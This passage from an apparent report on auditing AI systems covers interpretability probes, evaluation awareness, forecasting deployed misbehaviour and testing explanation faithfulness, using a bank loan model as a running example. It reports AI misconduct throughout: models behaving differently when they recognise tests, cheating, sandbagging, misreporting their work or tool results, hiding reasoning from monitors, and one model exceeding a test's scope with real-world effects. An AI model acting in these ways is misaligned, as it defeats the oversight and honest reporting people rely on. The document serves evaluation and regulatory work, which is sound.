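Here d₁ to dₘ are the patterns and f₁ to fₘ are the amounts of each. Training penalises the network for reconstructing the activation h badly and for using many patterns at once, so most of the amounts are zero. Researchers label each pattern by looking at the inputs that produce large amounts of it. In a bank's loan model, for example, they might find a pattern that is strong for applicants from a few neighbourhoods. The label is an educated guess, and the sum never reproduces h perfectly.

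When reviewers already know what they are looking for, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations. To check a loan model for a stand-in for ethnicity, they would take applicants whose ethnicity they know, record the model's activations for each one, and fit a formula such as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe's output p is the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to a particular group, and w and b are numbers set by fitting. Reviewers then test the probe on applicants they did not use for fitting. They need to compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common group. If 90% of applicants belong to one group, that guess is right 90% of the time, so 91% accuracy from the probe would mean very little.

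A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information the probe was trained to detect, but the model may not use it. An applicant's postcode carries some information about ethnicity, so a probe for ethnicity might work even on a model that gives postcodes no weight in its decisions.

To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers weaken or strengthen the pattern while the model processes the same input and see whether the output changes. Suppose the loan model refuses 30% of minority applicants and 20% of others. If weakening the pattern lowers the minority figure to 22% and leaves the other at 20%, the model was using something in that pattern. Researchers should also disturb other patterns by the same amount, since any disturbance might change some decisions. Even then, the pattern might represent local house prices as well as ethnicity, and the reviewers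 would have to separate the two.

Anthropic has recently used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which generates descriptions of a model's activations in ordinary English. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features. But because a trained network produces them, they could be fluent and wrong, so researchers still need to confirm important findings with an intervention.

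### What Anthropic found inside its models

For the September card, Anthropic gave this tool to an automated investigator based on Claude. The investigator read transcripts of the model's behaviour and looked for places where the internal descriptions differed from or went beyond what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings, staff reviewed the groups, and the company published ten of the resulting patterns. In one, the model left out a caveat that it internally represented as important. In another, it reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action after the internal descriptions suggested that it had already decided.

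In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two versions. It wrote that the second had won "decisively" in its runs, but it had no means of running code in that chat. The internal descriptions for that passage included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

A careful reader could have caught this false claim from the transcript alone, because the chat had no tools for running code. The inspection adds evidence about the kind of error, which matters because a model that has confused a plan with a result may need different training from one that internally represents its statement as invented.

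Anthropic found the ten patterns consistent with earlier models and did not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment. The evidence for this is limited because all the activations came from an early version of the model. The investigator also worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the results cannot show how often these patterns occur in ordinary use. The sample would probably have missed a worrying internal state behind a harmless-looking answer.

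Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal while internally representing them as transgressive. Researchers also suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded, which changed how it communicated in coding exercises. This intervention is stronger evidence than a description of an activation because it shows that the representation affected what the model wrote.

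### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. It is fairly simple to measure when the model states it. For the September card, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read records of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful outputs. Opus 4.8 flagged any case in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. It flagged most of the longer coding episodes at the start of this training, and the rate changed little afterwards. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5.1 did not exploit the grader in most of the flagged cases.

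A model's unstated awareness that it is being tested leaves no trace in its text, so researchers have to look for it in the activations. In one simulated test, Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending friends and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned a test, yet at several points the descriptions of the model's activations included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". Its written reasoning didn't consider whether the scenario was a roleplay until much later, and then only briefly.

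For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic measured how often this happens across its automated behavioural audit, in which other models tested the new model in thousands of scenarios. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the method and results from the model's card. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant no sign of evaluation awareness in the activations, 2 to 5 meant weak evidence of awareness or awareness unconnected to what the model did, and 6 or more meant the investigator had connected the awareness to a specific choice or action.

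| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages leave out transcripts in which the model recognised a test but the investigator saw no effect, so the total rate of recognition could be higher. They also depend on a judge model's assessment that awareness influenced a choice, which is weaker evidence than an intervention. As cheema objects, the card's wording makes it hard to tell how common awareness was, and Anthropic offers little estimate of how much or in which direction it changed the model's behaviour.

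The direction and size of the change determine how misleading a test is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share a of the test cases, the test will measure a rate of:

a × 0.1% + (1 − a) × 1%

If the model recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 0.55%. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate is about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the 1% rate in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make the figure more precise but no closer to 1%. An upper limit from the rule of three also applies only to behaviour under test conditions, so the rate in real use could be higher.

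One small experiment found a large effect of this kind. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) tested two models on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one task, and the added line was the one that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments. But if the result holds, a test that was reasonably trustworthy for one version became misleading for the next within about ten weeks.

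Models do not always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being evaluated. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers later reported that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised an artificial scenario, and that "it depends on what the model thinks the environment is for". Gemini acted unethically more often when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a capability challenge. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, also found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use.

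In the September card, Anthropic also describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 internally represented a scenario as a test and behaved well, and others in which it represented the scenario as fake and complied with a request it should have refused. A reviewer therefore cannot correct a test result by assuming that real behaviour will be worse.

Awareness of being tested can also inflate a model's scores on tests of ability. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way doesn't measure the model's skill at searching.

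### Tests that miss what they are meant to measure

A model could pass a badly designed test even if it never recognised that it was being tested. To measure the risk of manipulation, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 that had received less training to refuse harmful requests. This version ran simulated influence campaigns and scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, within the range Anthropic associates with its second risk tier. The company still considered the result inconclusive. The scores were too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets, and persuading them does not show that the model could persuade real people.

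A human or automated grader may also misread the result. When peralice ran a set of cheating tests on Fable 5.2, the model seemed almost perfectly honest, and the few flagged cases looked like grader errors. Closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solutions, reporting different numbers from those used in its code.

The most serious example involves Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards used for general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

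The failure occurred in 21% of runs, so a small sample cannot explain why internal testing missed it. The test's conditions mattered more than its size, as with the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib. Anthropic acknowledges in the September card that its own evaluations missed the recent incidents, which outside evaluators caught. Partly as a result, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

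Anthropic also notes that its automated audit includes relatively few scenarios in which several AI systems work together, and few very long tasks. It writes that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise, and considers this an inherent limit of behavioural testing. For Mythos 5.1, the audit comprised about 4,100 investigations. If they were independent and none showed a certain behaviour, the rule of three would put the upper limit on that behaviour's rate at about 1 in 1,400. But they came from only about 2,100 sets of instructions, many of them used by two different investigators, so the real limit is probably higher. However, the audit deliberately creates situations that might provoke bad behaviour, which could make a failure more likely to appear than in an ordinary conversation.

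### Why inspection cannot rule out a dangerous mechanism

Inspection is better at showing that a mechanism exists than at showing that it doesn't. If reviewers of a lending model find an internal pattern that stands in for ethnicity, and loan decisions change when they weaken it, they have good evidence of a problem. Failing to find such a pattern is informative only to the extent that the search was thorough, which nobody can yet measure well.

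A dictionary of features describes each activation incompletely, so a dangerous computation could lie in the part it leaves out. It could also involve several features whose labels each seem harmless. Probes are limited because reviewers need examples to train them. Reviewers can train a probe to detect a stand-in for ethnicity by using examples of applicants from different groups, but they have no examples of a failure that nobody has thought of.

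Like a drug trial, an inspection of activations covers only a sample of cases, because activations exist only while the model is processing an input. If an unusual phrase triggers a harmful behaviour and no reviewer enters that phrase, the recorded activations may contain no sign of the behaviour. The mechanism is still present in the weights, but researchers cannot yet derive a full account of a large model's behaviour from its weights.

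A model that deliberately hid its intentions or abilities would be even harder to inspect, and Anthropic notes that a sufficiently clever one might fool the company's assessments. Anthropic checked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, in 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cyber tests. It found no sign that sandbagging had affected the results. But the check covered only the model's visible text, and a model that controls its written reasoning well, as Mythos 5.1 does, might leave few signs of sandbagging there.

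Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 could misbehave so rarely that a pre-release test would miss it. Researchers asked the model to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, in 1% of its responses. When they gave it neither a source of randomness nor a procedure for creating one, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. With such help, it took the action in some samples, but fewer than 1%. Anthropic does not find this shortfall reassuring, because misbehavior that is rarer than intended is harder to catch. The experiment tested only whether the model could do this on request, not whether it would try unprompted.

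Developers can partly measure how well their inspection methods work by planting faults. One team trains a copy of the model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. If the second team found 18 of 20 planted faults, reviewers would have some basis for trusting a search that found nothing in the real model. However, faults that arise by accident in training may be harder to find than planted ones, and some mechanisms will probably be discovered only after release, when someone investigates a harm.

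A regulator can require a developer to report which mechanisms it searched for, which model version and inputs it used, and how many planted faults its methods missed. No developer could honestly certify that a large model contains no dangerous mechanism.

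## Forecasting deployed behaviour before release

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous mechanism may still be able to estimate how often its model will misbehave in use. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have extrapolated from small tests to much larger numbers of requests. OpenAI has taken real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. Both methods let a developer estimate before release what it would otherwise learn only afterwards, and anyone with access to the usage data can later check the estimate.

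### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three uses only the number of failures in a test. If a model refuses 1,000 dangerous requests, the upper limit on its failure rate is the same whether it was never likely to comply or nearly complied several times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use these near misses.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request might produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. A developer can estimate p by sending the request many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, the developer can calculate p directly from the probability the model assigns to each word.

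The method converts each p into a score, which rises as p rises:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n requests, the riskiest should be roughly a one-in-n case, so they set S equal to 1/n and solve for its score:

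Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast for the riskiest request is then p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. The fitted line puts p at 1 in 10,000 for a one-in-100 request and at 1 in 1,000 for a one-in-1,000 request, so −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The line implies that −ln p will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests. At 100,000 requests it reaches 3.89, or a p of about 2%. The developer should therefore expect someone to send a request that works about once in 50 attempts, even though no request in the test came close to that rate.

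A large deployment can be risky even when each request is very unlikely to produce dangerous output. If 100,000 people each send a request with a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one request produces them is about 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across four Claude models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% were.

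A simpler "log-normal" method fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary requests influence the forecast as much as risky ones. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The new method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so many of the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range must have missed by a factor of thousands. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

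The largest deployments in these tests had fewer requests than a popular chatbot receives in an hour, so forecasts for billions of requests would rely on the trend line continuing far beyond the data. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones, which would not hold if attackers changed their wording after each refusal.

Another difficulty is the number of replies needed. Most harmful behaviours can take many forms, so a developer has to estimate p by repeated sampling. Drawing 100 replies to each of 1,000 requests means generating 100,000 replies. In a smaller experiment of this kind, Jones and colleagues sometimes had to draw 500 replies per request because 100 produced too few failures to fit a line.

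### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Tail extrapolation leaves open where a developer can find requests that resemble real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take them from the users of the previous model. Their method has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
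2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for an AI grader for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders assess real conversations with the new model. The developer checks whether it missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the direction it predicted, and how close the forecasts were.

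Williams and colleagues applied this to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern prohibited content and sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

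For nine of the content categories, the team could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the usual test predicted 7 (54%). In three of its six misses, the usual test found no extremist content from either model, so it could not predict a change.

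Nobody knows which changes will be large until the model is in use. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16, a much narrower lead than for large changes alone. The key points at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* give the 92% figure without limiting it to large changes.

The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates, on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. This mainly shows that the simulation can tell common faults from rare ones, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the rates of GPT-5.2.

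### Where the forecasts failed

Before examining the results for GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered a prediction that its simulation would beat a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2. The results did not support this prediction. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
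|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, so a forecast of no change was often accurate, but such a forecast cannot predict an increase. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its predictions were closer to the actual rates than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

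The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The real rate was also about three times GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, whereas the forecast implied a decrease.

Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit in the third step. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulation of that release and found that the audit would have revealed the fault before launch. This was a retrospective test of one fairly common behaviour, so it shows little about how the audit would handle subtler faults.

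The team registered two sets of forecasts, but only the first, dated 6 March 2026, preceded GPT-5.4's release. The team then improved the simulation and registered the second set, which the table shows, on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not beat forecasts based on the previous model's rates or on the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin. The second set did better than the forecasts based on the difficult prompts, but the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the results, so they do not treat it as confirmed.

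### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can fail because users behave differently with the new model or because the simulation does not reproduce the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. If F is the original forecast, S is the rate in this second simulation and A is the actual rate, then:

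F/A = (F/S) × (S/A)

The first ratio measures the effect of using conversations from the wrong model. The second measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product, because both of its terms use the same model and conversations. If F is 6, S is 12 and A is 36, the old conversations halve the estimate and the imperfect simulation divides it by three. The two errors can also partly cancel. If F were 24, the forecast would look fairly good despite both errors.

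For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software differed from the software serving real users, and they have since changed the simulation's software. This is encouraging, because a developer has more control over its software than over its users. However, a developer can check how much of the error comes from the simulation for a new model only after release, when it has real conversations to replay.

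OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that its simulation of deployment found no calculator hacking. OpenAI had already tested the improved simulation on GPT-5.5 and found a median error of a factor of 1.5, though some errors were too large to be due to chance. Because an earlier version had missed about 95% of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the finding of zero is reassuring only if the new version reproduces that behaviour well.

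The study also left out much of OpenAI's traffic. It covered only ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, and developers who build the model into their own products. The last two groups are the most likely to connect the model to unusual tools and databases, so the forecasts provide little evidence about failures that arise from those connections.

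Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and send commands to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the response to each command, using the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of each task. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time with these aids, which is close to guessing, and 11.6% of the time without them.

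### Whether models recognise the simulation

Because the messages come from real users, a replayed conversation should contain fewer signs of a test than a conventional test does. Williams and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional tests. The real conversations it mislabelled were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

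The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for remarks about how someone might grade or monitor it. They found such remarks in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and between 0.8% and 76% of conventional tests. These measures rely on text, so they would miss the unstated awareness that Anthropic found in its models' activations.

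The advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last figure is not perfectly comparable because the original tasks involved several models.

In this simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not seem to explain its better result.

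### Publishing forecasts and checking them

If a developer publishes a forecast of a model's deployed behaviour before release, outsiders can later check it against what the model actually does. They cannot check an ordinary test score this way, because it measures only the model's behaviour in the test. A duty to publish forecasts would therefore apply at both stages, with the forecast due before release and the comparison due after it.

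OpenAI has begun to forecast deployed behaviour voluntarily. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the company's harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000. If the two figures are comparable, the published forecast was about a quarter too low, but closer than the revised simulation's 36.5. OpenAI used the estimates mainly to look for large increases that would need further investigation.

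The next round of forecasts went less well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast violations of the same policy in about 0.056% of replies, and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. When GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation. Improving the simulation was reasonable, but it left the public with untested predictions.

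A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to keep the old graders and software until they finish the comparison. Williams and colleagues measured the outcome for GPT-5.4 between 7 and 21 days after release, so the wait need not be long. The rule should also fix the categories in advance and require developers to report the previous model's rates alongside each forecast. Without those rates, readers might credit a developer with foresight when behaviour had changed little since the previous model.

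Checking forecasts against actual use can also support the forecasting method, as it did for OpenAI's coding agents. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of employees' use then found an increase of similar size.

Outsiders cannot yet repeat these checks with the company's own data. To test what outsiders could do with public data, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44 times, up from 1.75 times with the company's data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to support a release decision. Outsiders also cannot usually see a model's full chain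 of thought. Without it, the average error for the deception-related categories was 3.1 times rather than 2.5 times, although this difference could be due to chance. An auditor would do better with supervised access to recent conversations.

### What a forecast depends on

Replaying conversations requires an earlier deployment. A bank replacing one loan model with another can run last year's applications through the new one to forecast how many self-employed people it will refuse. A bank automating its decisions for the first time also has old applications, but it has no record of how its staff respond to a model's score.

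The new users must also resemble the old ones. People may give a more capable model harder tasks, or connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer collected the conversations. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for the same model than between successive models, though changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. They simulated only one reply at a time, which leaves out failures that develop slowly, although longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

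Simulating deployment cannot forecast very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages and presents the method as an addition to adversarial testing. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. A developer might also apply tail extrapolation to replayed conversations, which would provide the realistic requests that extrapolation needs.

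Finally, the grader has to recognise the fault. The team that audited GPT-5.4 after its release found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that any it had missed occurred in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies. This conclusion depends on the team's assumption that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations.

Many of the graders rely on the chain of thought to detect deception. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. The fall from 73 serious flags to 34 could therefore be partly due to the grader having less evidence in the chain of thought, although OpenAI's other tests also found that Astra behaved better.

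Even an accurate forecast gives only the rate of a fault, not its cause. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would wrongly claim to have completed a task in 281 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was about 259. That forecast helps a developer decide whether to release the model, but it does not show whether the false claims came from a faulty tool, a misunderstood request or training that rewarded confident reports, each of which would need a different remedy. It also cannot explain to a user why she received one of those replies.

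## Explanations of individual decisions: testing the method and giving the reasons

Regulators can check compliance with a duty to give reasons at two times. Before release, a bank can show that its method for producing reasons works on past applications. After a refusal, the applicant or a regulator can check whether the reasons in the applicant's letter are right.

The main property to test in advance is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the output. A plausible explanation may be unfaithful, as when a loan applicant is told "Your debts are high for your income" but the model rejected her because of her postcode. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) warn that common explanation methods are often persuasive but wrong, and that some identify important words no better than random choice.

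Researchers seldom know the true reason for a model's output, so they can rarely compare an explanation with it directly. Instead, they change the inputs listed as important in the explanation and check whether the output changes, or they plant an influence on the output and check whether the explanation includes it.

### Altering the inputs said to matter

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. One way to calculate it is to remove the input and run the model again:

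aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without input i)

Here x is the applicant's file, f(x) is her score and aᵢ is the contribution of input i. Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly.

If an attribution is faithful, hiding the inputs it ranks highest should damage the model's performance more than hiding inputs at random. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy falls to 84% when researchers mask a random fifth of the words, and to 61% when they mask the fifth that the attribution ranks highest. The 23-point gap suggests that the model relied on words that the attribution ranked highly. Researchers repeat the test with larger shares masked and combine the gaps into one measure.

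This test can mislead because a review with half its words missing is unlike anything the model was trained on. The model's accuracy might fall because the text is strange and not because the missing words mattered. Some researchers retrain the model on masked text, but then they are testing a different model from the one in use.

Madsen and colleagues avoid this by masking words during the final stage of training. They leave half of the examples intact and mask a random share of the words in the others, from none to all. This makes the model familiar with masked text, which they confirm with a statistical test on its internal activations. They also recalculate the attribution after each round of masking, because a word's importance can depend on which other words remain. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", masking one may not change the prediction until the other is masked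 too.

The method was applied to 16 datasets and nine kinds of attribution. Attributions calculated by masking were generally more faithful than those based on gradients, but the test also uses masking, so it may favour methods that work the same way.

A reviewer who wants this test has to ask for it before launch, because a developer cannot add the special training later without changing the model. A bank that passed the test with its March model would also need to repeat it for its June model, because earlier studies cited by Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

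### Planting a known influence

Researchers can test an attribution method by training a model to rely on a feature they chose, which gives them something close to a known correct answer. They might add a meaningless word to many positive reviews in the training data, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and check whether the attribution ranks the word highly. Madsen and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind and point out that a result on altered data may not apply to the real model.

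Tests that plant a known influence in a model have exposed serious failures in explanation methods. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on artefacts such as a visible tag or a blurred background. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially when it was inconspicuous, like blur. Attributions also sometimes highlighted an artefact the model was not using.

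A developer could even design a model to pass. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP are popular attribution methods that send a model many altered copies of a record. The researchers' model discriminated by race or sex on real records but followed a harmless rule whenever a record looked artificial. The explanations often named the harmless factor. An outside assessor should therefore choose the test cases and keep them secret.

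### A language model's written reasoning

A language model's chain of thought looks like a ready-made explanation. To test it, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint to one version, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. The score is:

faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

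If a hint changes 200 answers and the model acknowledges it in 50 of them, the score is 25%. Careful studies also correct for answers that would have changed by chance.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They steered two models towards wrong answers, either by having the user suggest one or by giving worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the user's suggestions caused the largest drop. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the influence.

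Models trained to reason at length do better, but unevenly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers it had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a deliberate fault in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the fault almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

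*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint test on several families of reasoning models and found that faithfulness varied substantially between them. All the families acknowledged hints involving social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, less often than hints that involved breaking rules, such as a stolen answer key. This is a problem for a bank, because its model is much more likely to be influenced by social pressure, such as a loan officer's remark about an applicant.

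The overall score in this study was 69.7% with one automated grader and 82.6% with another. For hints based on the user's opinion, the graders differed by 43 percentage points. If a regulator set a pass mark of 75%, the choice of grader would decide the result. These scores are also not evidence of an improvement since 2025, because the graders, models and hints differ from those used then.

The result also depends on which text the researchers examine. Many models write private reasoning first and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword count in which 87.5% of the private reasoning acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the answers did. An auditor who reads the private reasoning might rate the system well even though most of its users never learn of the influence. If the law requires an explanation for the applicant, the bank should test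 the text the applicant receives.

Researchers can also alter a model's written reasoning and check whether its final answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning. How much the alterations changed the answers varied greatly between tasks. On most tasks, the larger models they studied depended on their written reasoning less than the smaller ones did.

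All these tests can show that an explanation method fails, but passing them is evidence only about the influences that testers thought to plant. A model's explanations might mention every expert opinion and still leave out the effect of an applicant's surname.

### One loan refusal from test to challenge

Suppose an American bank uses a neural network that scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and approves those with at least 60. One applicant scores 52. To find the reasons for her rejection, the bank's software replaces her values one at a time with those typical of people who scored just above 60, and runs the model again after each change.

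| Factor | Her value | Typical value | Her score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45% | 30% | 61 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 6 | 2 | 57 |
| Length of credit history | 14 months | 60 months | 55 |
| Annual income | $46,000 | $48,000 | 53 |

The software turns the largest increases into reason codes, which are standard phrases for a refusal letter. In this example, the reasons are debt payments, recent inquiries and length of credit history.

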